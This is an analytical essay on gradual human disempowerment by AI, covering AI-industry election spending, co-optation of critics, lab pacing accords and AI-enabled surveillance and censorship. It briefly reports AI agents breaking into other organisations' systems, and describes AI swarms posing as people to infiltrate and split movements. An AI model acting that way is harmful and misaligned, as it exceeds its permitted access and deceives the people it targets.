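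The economy influences the governments and public opinion that might be expected to keep it in check. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway both politicians and the public. An AI company could likewise spend what it saves through automation on lobbying and advertising, get rules that allow more automation, and then have more savings to spend the same way.

Using one system to repair another can also produce what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. For example, a basic income paid from AI profits would leave people dependent on the state, which could then threaten to withhold payments, for instance from anyone arrested at a protest. Other remedies carry similar risks. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear, and giving voters more direct control makes the state more vulnerable to anyone who can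 manipulate voters.

These are good reasons to design the payments carefully, but not to do without them. If every citizen automatically received the same payment, and no official could stop it for one person, citizens would be harder to threaten than if they had to apply every month. They would also be much better able to protest than people with no income.

### Replies to Kulveit and colleagues

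In his February 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that people tend to move the problem to a field they know less about, as when an economist assumes that the state will redistribute the gains. The complaint is reasonable, but assigning a problem to the state is not always an evasion. States eventually restricted tobacco advertising, even though the industry had plenty of money to resist.

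*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams are cheaper or better, they could outcompete people working without AI, even when the teams' work reflects their human members' values less well than those members' unaided work would. People could then lose influence while keeping their jobs, so employment figures would not show the loss.

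By contrast, *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political influence, though not a gradual change in their own culture. Opponents of automation should therefore have some warning.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and related work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption seems to be the weakest point of the gradual disempowerment argument. People who expect to lose their livelihoods can vote, strike and block construction while they still have leverage, and AI companies need huge new data centres that local opponents can delay. Gradual disempowerment requires automation to advance faster than people react in these ways.

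### What AI money bought in 2025 and 2026

American politics offers an early test of whether the AI industry can influence policy by spending money. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Many technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave these companies part of what they wanted.

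Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs that favours light national regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), while official filings showed $50.8 million (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). The larger figure includes non-profit groups. The main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

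A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and receives part of its money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that it spent over $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won in November 2026. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. That success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of them were running in safe seats. The best-known contests went less well for the industry:

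| Contest in 2026 | Spending by AI-linked groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois House primary, March | Over $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| New York House primary, June | $8 million against Alex Bores, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate seat, November | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| House seats in Montana and North Carolina, November | Over $500,000 for Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | Both lost |

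Fortune (2026) reports the Illinois spending, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the higher figure for Graham, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the figure for Flint and Buckhout. The defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI law, was the industry's most prominent success, but it is poor evidence that money decides such races, because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent against him. Graham's defeat is also hard to interpret, because although Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, Republicans did badly across the country in 2026, including in places where AI was not much of an issue.

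*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines the spending of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. The side the industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

Public hostility to AI probably contributed to these losses. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape several key races. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% considered AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. That figure may exaggerate how much the issue mattered, since HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in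 the Midterms* (2026) notes that voters in pre-election polls did not rank AI high among their concerns.

The donors adjusted to this hostility. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed official filings and found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS. Brockman also backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

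So the industry could not simply buy the elections it wanted, at least while most voters still had jobs and disliked its product. But donors can gain influence without winning close races. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from regulating AI. A count of races won and lost leaves out legislators who quietly drop a bill, and the 41 winners may remember who supported them. Whether the new Congress overrides state AI laws will be a better measure of the industry's influence. Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

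## How could opposing groups be bought off, taken over or divided?

An industry that cannot defeat its opponents in elections may still be able to win some of them over. Researchers studied this tactic, called co-optation, in government agencies, protest movements and dictatorships long before anyone applied the idea to AI companies. Their work suggests that opponents often gain something when they are given a say in decisions, so it is hard to tell whether those who accept have given up or are getting results.

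### Co-optation before AI

The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) made co-optation a standard concept. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South, where local elites could have fought it as federal interference. Selznick studied its records and interviewed its staff in the early 1940s, and found that it had handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges were close to the Farm Bureau, the lobby of better-off farmers, which then defended the TVA in Congress.

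The TVA made concessions in return for this support. Its agricultural staff sided with the colleges against another federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers, and they left out the colleges that served Black farmers. They also got the TVA to abandon its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organisation gives real influence to people who could harm it. In formal co-optation, people get seats and duties but little say. This happened with the county associations of farmers who helped to test the TVA's fertiliser.

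Selznick studied only one case, and later historians interpreted it differently. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* gives more weight than Selznick did to conflicts among New Deal politicians and to outright domination. If Colignon is right, some of what looks like a bargain with the farm lobby was a defeat for one faction inside the TVA.

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) studied 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. Gamson measured their success by acceptance and new advantages. A group gained acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for its members, for example by consulting it, negotiating with it or formally recognizing it. It gained new advantages if the people it spoke for got at least some of what it had asked for, during the challenge or within 15 years of its end.

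| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 20 groups (full response) | 5 groups (co-optation) |
| **Not accepted** | 6 groups (pre-emption) | 22 groups (collapse) |

Of the 25 accepted groups, 5 got only recognition. Of the 28 groups that were not accepted, 22 got nothing. So acceptance usually went with real gains, although it may not have caused them. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and argued that groups mostly succeeded when a war or economic crisis had shaken the country, however they were organised. Gamson's second measure is also generous, because a group that won a small part of its programme could count as a success.

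Dictators also co-opt their opponents, and some create parliaments to do it. In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argue that a dictator who needs cooperation from outsiders, or fears that they will rebel, can offer them money or changes in policy. Bargaining over policy requires a place where opponents can make demands without street protests, and a legislature with parties provides one. Gandhi and Przeworski used data on dictators since 1946 to estimate how extensive these institutions needed to be in each ruler's circumstances. Rulers whose institutions fell short of the estimate tended to lose power sooner.

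Jordan is an example of such a bargain. After riots over price rises in April 1989, King Hussein held the first general election since 1967. The Muslim Brotherhood won 22 of the 80 seats and in 1991 briefly ran five ministries, including education. This gave it some influence over policy, but the king still controlled the electoral rules. In 1993 he changed the voting system, and the Brotherhood's party lost seats.

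Critics of this research, such as Thomas Pepinsky, point out that the conditions that lead a dictator to create a legislature may also be what keeps him in power. But even if legislatures do less than Gandhi and Przeworski think, their theory implies that if AI took away most people's leverage, the owners of an automated economy would have little reason to co-opt them after the transition.

### Benefits and tools that opponents come to need

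A government may have less need to bargain for people's support if they depend on it. Mexican governments distributed roughly half of the country's land to peasant communities between 1917 and 1992. For most of that time the peasants could not legally sell or mortgage the land, so they relied on the state for credit and fertiliser. Michael Albertus and colleagues (2016) argue that this suited the ruling party, which held the presidency for 71 years, because peasants who needed credit the next year had reason to vote for the party.

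AI services could create the same kind of dependence. A charity that fights evictions might use a company's AI model to advise tenants, and after a few years have no lawyers left who could do the work without it. The company would not need to threaten the charity, because its director could see that campaigning against the company's new data centre might mean losing access to the model. This is conjecture, and the risk would be smaller if the charity could switch to a competing model or run one on its own computers.

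Benefits can also make people more willing to fight. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell found that older Americans became much more politically active as Social Security, the public pension, grew. When politicians proposed cuts, pensioners wrote to Congress in large numbers. Pensioners had a legal right to their money, whereas Mexican officials could decide who got credit. Opponents are therefore easiest to buy off with benefits that someone can take away from individuals.

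Competition can push objectors into using a technology even when nobody offers them anything. In 1958 the economist Willard Cochrane described this process in American farming as a treadmill. The first farmers to buy a better machine produce more cheaply and make a profit. Once most farmers have it, prices fall, and the rest must buy one or sell the farm, even if they dislike the machine. Illustrators who object to AI would face the same choice if clients came to expect AI-assisted work at half the price. Residents who write planning objections by hand would face it too if a developer's AI answered them by the hundred. The treadmill explains Ellul's claim that opponents must use technique to get anywhere.

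Groups that use AI can still criticise it, but they cannot boycott it, and their opponents can easily accuse them of hypocrisy. Groups can sometimes escape the pressure to use AI by agreeing on rules together. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI, though writers may use it if the studio consents. The writers were able to win these terms because the studios still needed them.

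### False members

Governments have long planted people in movements to steer or split them. In January 1969 the FBI tried to set the Black Panthers and a Chicago gang against each other by sending the gang's leader an anonymous letter saying the Panthers had a "hit" out on him. In May 2016, staff of a Russian company in St Petersburg used two fake Facebook pages to call a protest against an Islamic centre in Houston and a counter-protest in its defence, and real people came to both.

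Operations like these need a person to run every few false identities, and AI might remove that limit. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues, in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), describe a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write and adjust to people's reactions with little supervision. They expect such agents to enter online communities, learn how members talk and create the impression that an opinion is widely shared. A swarm could also tell each faction of a movement a different story about the other.

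AI accounts have already posed as people online. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, mostly to promote dubious cryptocurrency sites. They identified the accounts because some had posted the chatbot's refusals by mistake, so more careful operators would have escaped detection. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in a debating forum on Reddit and gave them invented life stories, including that of a trauma counsellor. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's users apparently did not notice until the researchers told the moderators. Neither case involved taking over a movement, and a swarm of AI accounts that joins a political group, stays for months and splits it remains a projection.

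False members would matter most in small groups that make decisions online. Suppose 30 members of a residents' association vote 18 to 12 to reject a company's offer. Seven false members voting to accept would change the result to 19–18 in favour. In a national vote, the same seven accounts would make no noticeable difference. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no measurable link between seeing Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in Americans' attitudes or votes.

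A group could keep out most false members by meeting in person or by asking an existing member to vouch for each new one. But these precautions slow a group's growth, and suspicion can damage it even when there are no infiltrators. An FBI memo from 1970 recommended more interviews with activists, partly to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Members who suspect that another faction consists of machines have little reason to compromise with it. Gamson found that groups that split into factions did much worse than those that stayed together.

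### Staying outside

A group can also refuse both the benefits and the tools. The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America with about 400,000 members, including children, have done this for over a century. They decide whether to accept a device mainly by considering what it would do to the community, as Donald Kraybill describes in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989). Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has unwritten rules called the *Ordnung*, which its members review twice a year before communion. Many districts let members ride in cars but not own them, because owners would travel further from their neighbours. The Amish of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, barred telephones from the home but later allowed several families to share one in a shed outside.

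This independence rests on things that the Amish do not control:

- **Land.** Families want farms near their church, and high prices around Lancaster have pushed many into small workshops or to cheaper states. If AI companies bid up land, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the Amish would be among the first to suffer.
- **Legal tolerance.** In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused to pay Social Security tax. Congress exempted self-employed Amish in 1965, on condition that they looked after their own members. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade.
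- **Trade.** When dairies began to require refrigerated tanks in the late 1960s, Lancaster's bishops allowed tanks cooled by diesel engines, and the dairies agreed not to collect milk on Sundays. The Amish could bargain because the dairies wanted their milk.

The government can easily tolerate the Amish because they are few and do not try to change how anyone else lives. It would probably refuse the same exemptions to a tenth of the population. The Amish example shows that a determined group can keep its own way of life inside a technological society, but it offers little to people who want to stop a technology from affecting everyone. The arrangement also restricts dissent within the group. Justice William Douglas objected in the 1972 case that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted, though they would find it harder to leave after so little schooling.

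### Critics who build AI

Many people who feared advanced AI joined the companies developing it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried about what one company might do with the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks and wondering whether to be in the field. He decided that the size of the risks depended on the choices of the people building AI. He later led research on large language models at OpenAI, then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

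In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that others will build AI whether or not he does, and that abstaining might leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic therefore tried to make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races in order to set an example also makes its rivals race, and that its example is still "woefully inadequate".

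In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter.

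The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for less than some headlines suggested. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. The signatories agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google, for instance, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

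*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development, and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". These statements conceded little, since the letter was a request to the government and contained no threat to the companies. Amodei himself had signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

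AI employees have used more forceful methods. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. Companies still compete fiercely for these employees. But if AI research becomes automated, as the letter's signatories expect, they will be among those who lose leverage.

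### The White House accord and what followed

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work that summer, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, critics outside the companies, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States first set rules for when its own companies may develop AI above a given level of capability. They argued that this would also slow Chinese companies by leaving them less to copy or steal.

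On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord. Each company committed to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and other reports. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei and Altman had pushed for government rules, but Trump called the accord "morally" binding and, when asked why it was not tougher, said that the executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

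The accord may have more force than its wording suggests. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. It also welcomes letting companies choose their own auditors, which a sceptic would call a weakness.

In October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is supposed to consult public interest and religious groups as well as AI companies. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI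 accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

International agreement has been narrower. Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a declaration called the Paris call. Its promises include some independent testing and shutting down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

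Anthropic went further on its own in November, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and will move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making the next model more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require the same kind of wait from all leading developers, for 60 to 90 days, and let the authorities block training they consider unsafe.

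### Absorbed or influential?

The first argument that the critics were absorbed is that the AI companies make the decisions themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. It also says that Anthropic disclosed a delay to investors in October, before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees but have not fully done so, partly to protect trade secrets.

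So far, AI companies have behaved much like the French employers in Boltanski and Chiapello's study, who gave up little control. The companies have accepted internal teams, auditors they choose and delays they can end, but no outsider has gained the power to stop a training run.

Those who think the critics gained influence can point to how much the companies' position has changed. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, delayed a model and asked for a law that would let the government stop him from training the next one. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which is some evidence for the race to the top. The absorption theory does not easily explain why Amodei would ask for binding limits. A cynic could answer that asking carries little risk while Congress is unlikely to act, or that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more.

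Gamson's measures help to separate what the critics have been given from what they have achieved:

| Critics | Acceptance | New advantages by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates inside AI companies | High, since some of them run the companies | Delays, more safety staff and some access for evaluators, all at the companies' discretion |
| Signatories of the July letter | High from Anthropic and OpenAI, less clear from the government | No agreed tools for pacing the field |
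| Outside critics who want binding limits | Partial, as the task force is supposed to consult public interest groups | No federal limit on the speed of development |

So the critics have won much more acceptance than new advantages. Gamson would classify this as co-optation if it were still true in 15 years. After five months it is too early to tell, and four out of five accepted groups in his sample did win some new advantages. Most of those groups were easier to classify, because their leaders did not also run the organisations they were challenging.

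The critics are also still pressing their challenge. Amodei asked for more in November than the letter had in July, and people outside the companies are still writing proposals. A bigger obstacle may be that the critics have not agreed on what to demand. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing, and that policymakers may therefore turn to a flawed version. Companies could then endorse the word and choose the meaning that constrains them least.

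## Do AI surveillance and censorship prevent protest?

People who want limits on AI can found organisations, sign letters and campaign in elections. Many governments try to stop their opponents before they can do these things, by watching them, deleting what they write and arresting those likely to organise others. The best evidence on whether technology helps governments do this comes from China, where local authorities adopted databases, cameras and facial recognition at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without them. Most of this evidence concerns systems from before 2020, which could recognise a face or a banned word but could not follow a conversation.

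### Why the first few protesters matter

The economist Timur Kuran argued in "Now Out of Never" (1991) that almost nobody foresaw the East European revolutions of 1989 because of preference falsification. So many people hid their dislike of communism that each of them underestimated how many others shared it. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Thresholds differ because some people hate the government more or fear punishment less. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had used thresholds in 1978 to explain riots.

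Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. Now suppose a police visit makes the person with threshold 1 slightly more cautious, so that they will join only after two others, while the other nine are as willing to protest as before. The person with threshold 0 still goes out, but nobody follows.

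How much an arrest reduces protest depends on who is arrested. If the police arrest the person with threshold 0, nobody protests. If they arrest the person with threshold 5, five people still protest, and if they arrest the person with threshold 9, the other nine do. A random arrest would leave 4.5 protesters on average. A government that can identify the people who would protest first therefore has little need to watch the rest.

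Real crowds are less fragile, because several people may have the same threshold. If there were two people at each level, twenty in all, no single arrest would stop the protest from spreading. Two arrests would stop it only if the police took both people with threshold 0, and two random arrests would have a 1 in 190 chance of doing that. So knowing whom to arrest becomes more valuable as the crowd grows.

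A government could also frighten everyone a little. If all ten thresholds rose by one, nobody would start protesting. But East Germany tried this with about 90,000 secret police staff and well over 100,000 informants, and 70,000 people still marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Kuran cites a survey from a year later in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

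### Arrests in place of handouts

Rulers who cannot tell which citizens would protest first can instead keep most people reasonably content. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that this is why many dictatorships pay for welfare and public services. This spending does not win over radicals, but it satisfies the moderates whom radicals need for a mass protest. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore expected places with better surveillance to make more arrests and spend less on welfare.

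Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China's Ministry of Public Security began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, won awards for completing this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. He compared how spending changed in the counties of the two groups.

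Security spending rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in the counties that finished early, depending on the estimation method. In a joint analysis of several budgets, security spending was about 29 million yuan higher per county than it would otherwise have been, and welfare spending was about 31 million yuan lower. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu used a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission to estimate that each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year. The average for all counties was 0.13. The gap closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that the remaining ones had learned to hide.

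The evidence on arrests is better than the evidence on public services. The two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the cameras arrived, and the result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are most common. Xu also counts a 4.7% relative fall in grain production as a sign of reduced public services, but the pilot areas may have been building on their farmland. The awards also raise doubt about the spending results, because governments that installed police databases quickly may already have cared more about policing. Still, this is the closest thing to a real example of a ruler moving from concessions to repression because repression became cheaper.

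### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 purchase contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. Unrest in a prefecture was followed by more purchases in the next quarter. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases were 0.2 standard deviations higher.

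The effect of the purchases is hard to measure because the places that buy the most AI are the ones that expect unrest. To address this, the researchers used the weather, which makes unrest more or less likely. Thunderstorms, for instance, helped to predict where unrest would occur on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

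A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather on protest by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because people still have to watch the footage. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect modern or well-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is a small step towards the automated security forces that a coup plotter would want.

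Police spending after unrest also helped the companies develop better tools for suppressing opposition to the government. Two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had released about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary customers.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. In the simplest estimate, the one-quarter reduction falls just short of statistical significance, although it is significant when the researchers account for population. The data would also understate unrest if police used facial recognition to break up gatherings before journalists heard about them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

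People may stay away from protests because they expect to be identified, even if the police never act. In later work summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu argues that digital surveillance deters political participation while provoking little resistance, drawing on experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that such effects wear off as people get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with. If so, a government would have to keep punishing some people to make others afraid.

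### What the censors deleted

Censorship can also keep people below their thresholds for protest by hiding how many others are ready to act. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before censors reached them, then later checked which had been removed. The posts covered 85 topics, and censors removed about 13% of them.

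The researchers identified what caused 87 sudden surges of discussion. When the cause was a protest or another event that might bring people together, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. For surges about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual. Censors left up harsh criticism of officials but deleted posts about a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, which had nothing to do with the government. They also deleted local posts praising an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

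These posts had appeared online before censors removed them, so the researchers could not see what automatic filters had blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), they therefore wrote their own posts. Assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, according to UC San Diego's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. The researchers found the same pattern, and even criticism of top leaders survived. They also set up their own social media site and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it.

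The staff recommended two or three human censors for every 50,000 users. Two-thirds of the sites had automatic filters, but most of these filters relied on keywords and could not distinguish a post about a riot in a town from one about the town's fruit harvest, so people had to correct their mistakes. From the staff's advice, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting government censors.

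*Dilemma of Criticism*, however, points out that the risk of collective action cannot explain every decision by the censors. Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller (2021) studied leaked records from a Chinese social media company and found that its decisions to report users to the authorities depended more on who was writing than on what they wrote. Influential people drew the most attention, which fits the idea of stopping early movers. The rules have also become stricter. Since 2013, Chinese courts have been able to imprison someone for a defamatory falsehood that others share 500 times. King and colleagues gathered their evidence between 2011 and 2013, so it ends only months after Xi Jinping took power in November 2012.

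### Language models start reading

A language model can do much of what the human censors did, because it can recognise sarcasm, euphemism and historical allusion. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a database that a security researcher had found on an unprotected server. It contained 133,000 Chinese texts, some as recent as December 2024, with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive ones. The texts included a complaint about police officers extorting money from businesspeople. They also included an old saying that the monkeys scatter when the tree falls, which a keyword filter would miss even though it can hint at the end of a regime.

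Neither example is a call to gather, so censors in 2011 might well have left both alone. Governments had to choose their targets partly because they never had enough human censors, and cheap automatic reading may lead them to delete ordinary complaints too. But nobody has established who built the database or whether any censor used it.

AI developers' reports on the misuse of their products provide more evidence. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and correct code for a monitoring tool. The tool was meant to search Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 the company described a user who wanted help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, by matching transport bookings with police records. OpenAI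 could see people drafting these plans, but it could not see whether the tools worked.

Another report, from February 2026, suggests that such work still takes a lot of human labour. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics living abroad. According to these progress reports, the campaign used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and staff had forged American court documents to get a critic's posts removed. OpenAI would have seen none of this if the user had chosen one of the capable Chinese models that anyone can run on their own computer, so developers' reports probably show only a small part of what governments do.

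Language models may help censors most in languages that few of them speak. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported in December 2025 that Chinese institutions were developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. The evidence that this research exists is stronger than the evidence that police rely on it. Models also tend to make more mistakes in languages with little text to train on, and in Xinjiang such mistakes can lead to people being detained.

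### Protesters and visa holders in democracies

Police in democracies use similar technology. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that the same features make such systems useful for repression in both democracies and autocracies, although in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ widely between types of government. The shared features included police access to records collected for other purposes, gaps in regulation, and human checks that staff ignored in practice.

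Two of the six systems are clearly connected with protest. Moscow's cameras use facial recognition, and Reuters reported in 2023 that they had played an important part in the arrest of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some people in the metro before they reached a demonstration, a direct attempt to remove early movers. The American system, made by Flock Safety, photographs passing cars and lets police forces search one another's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers often enter only a word or two as the reason for a search, so some of these may have concerned real crimes.

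Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* says that American authorities have used facial recognition to identify and punish protesters, but gives no details. In one documented case, in Minnesota in January 2026, Nicole Cleland was following immigration agents in her car to observe them when one called her by name and told her they had facial recognition. Three days later she learned she had lost access to a faster border-control programme. The timing suggests punishment but does not prove it. The agents have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which compares a face with government photographs.

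Foreign students have much more to lose. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. AI may have had little to do with the best-known cases. At a trial that July, an official testified that his team received a list of more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website run by private activists, and that human analysts wrote reports on some of these people. The judge ruled in September that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech.

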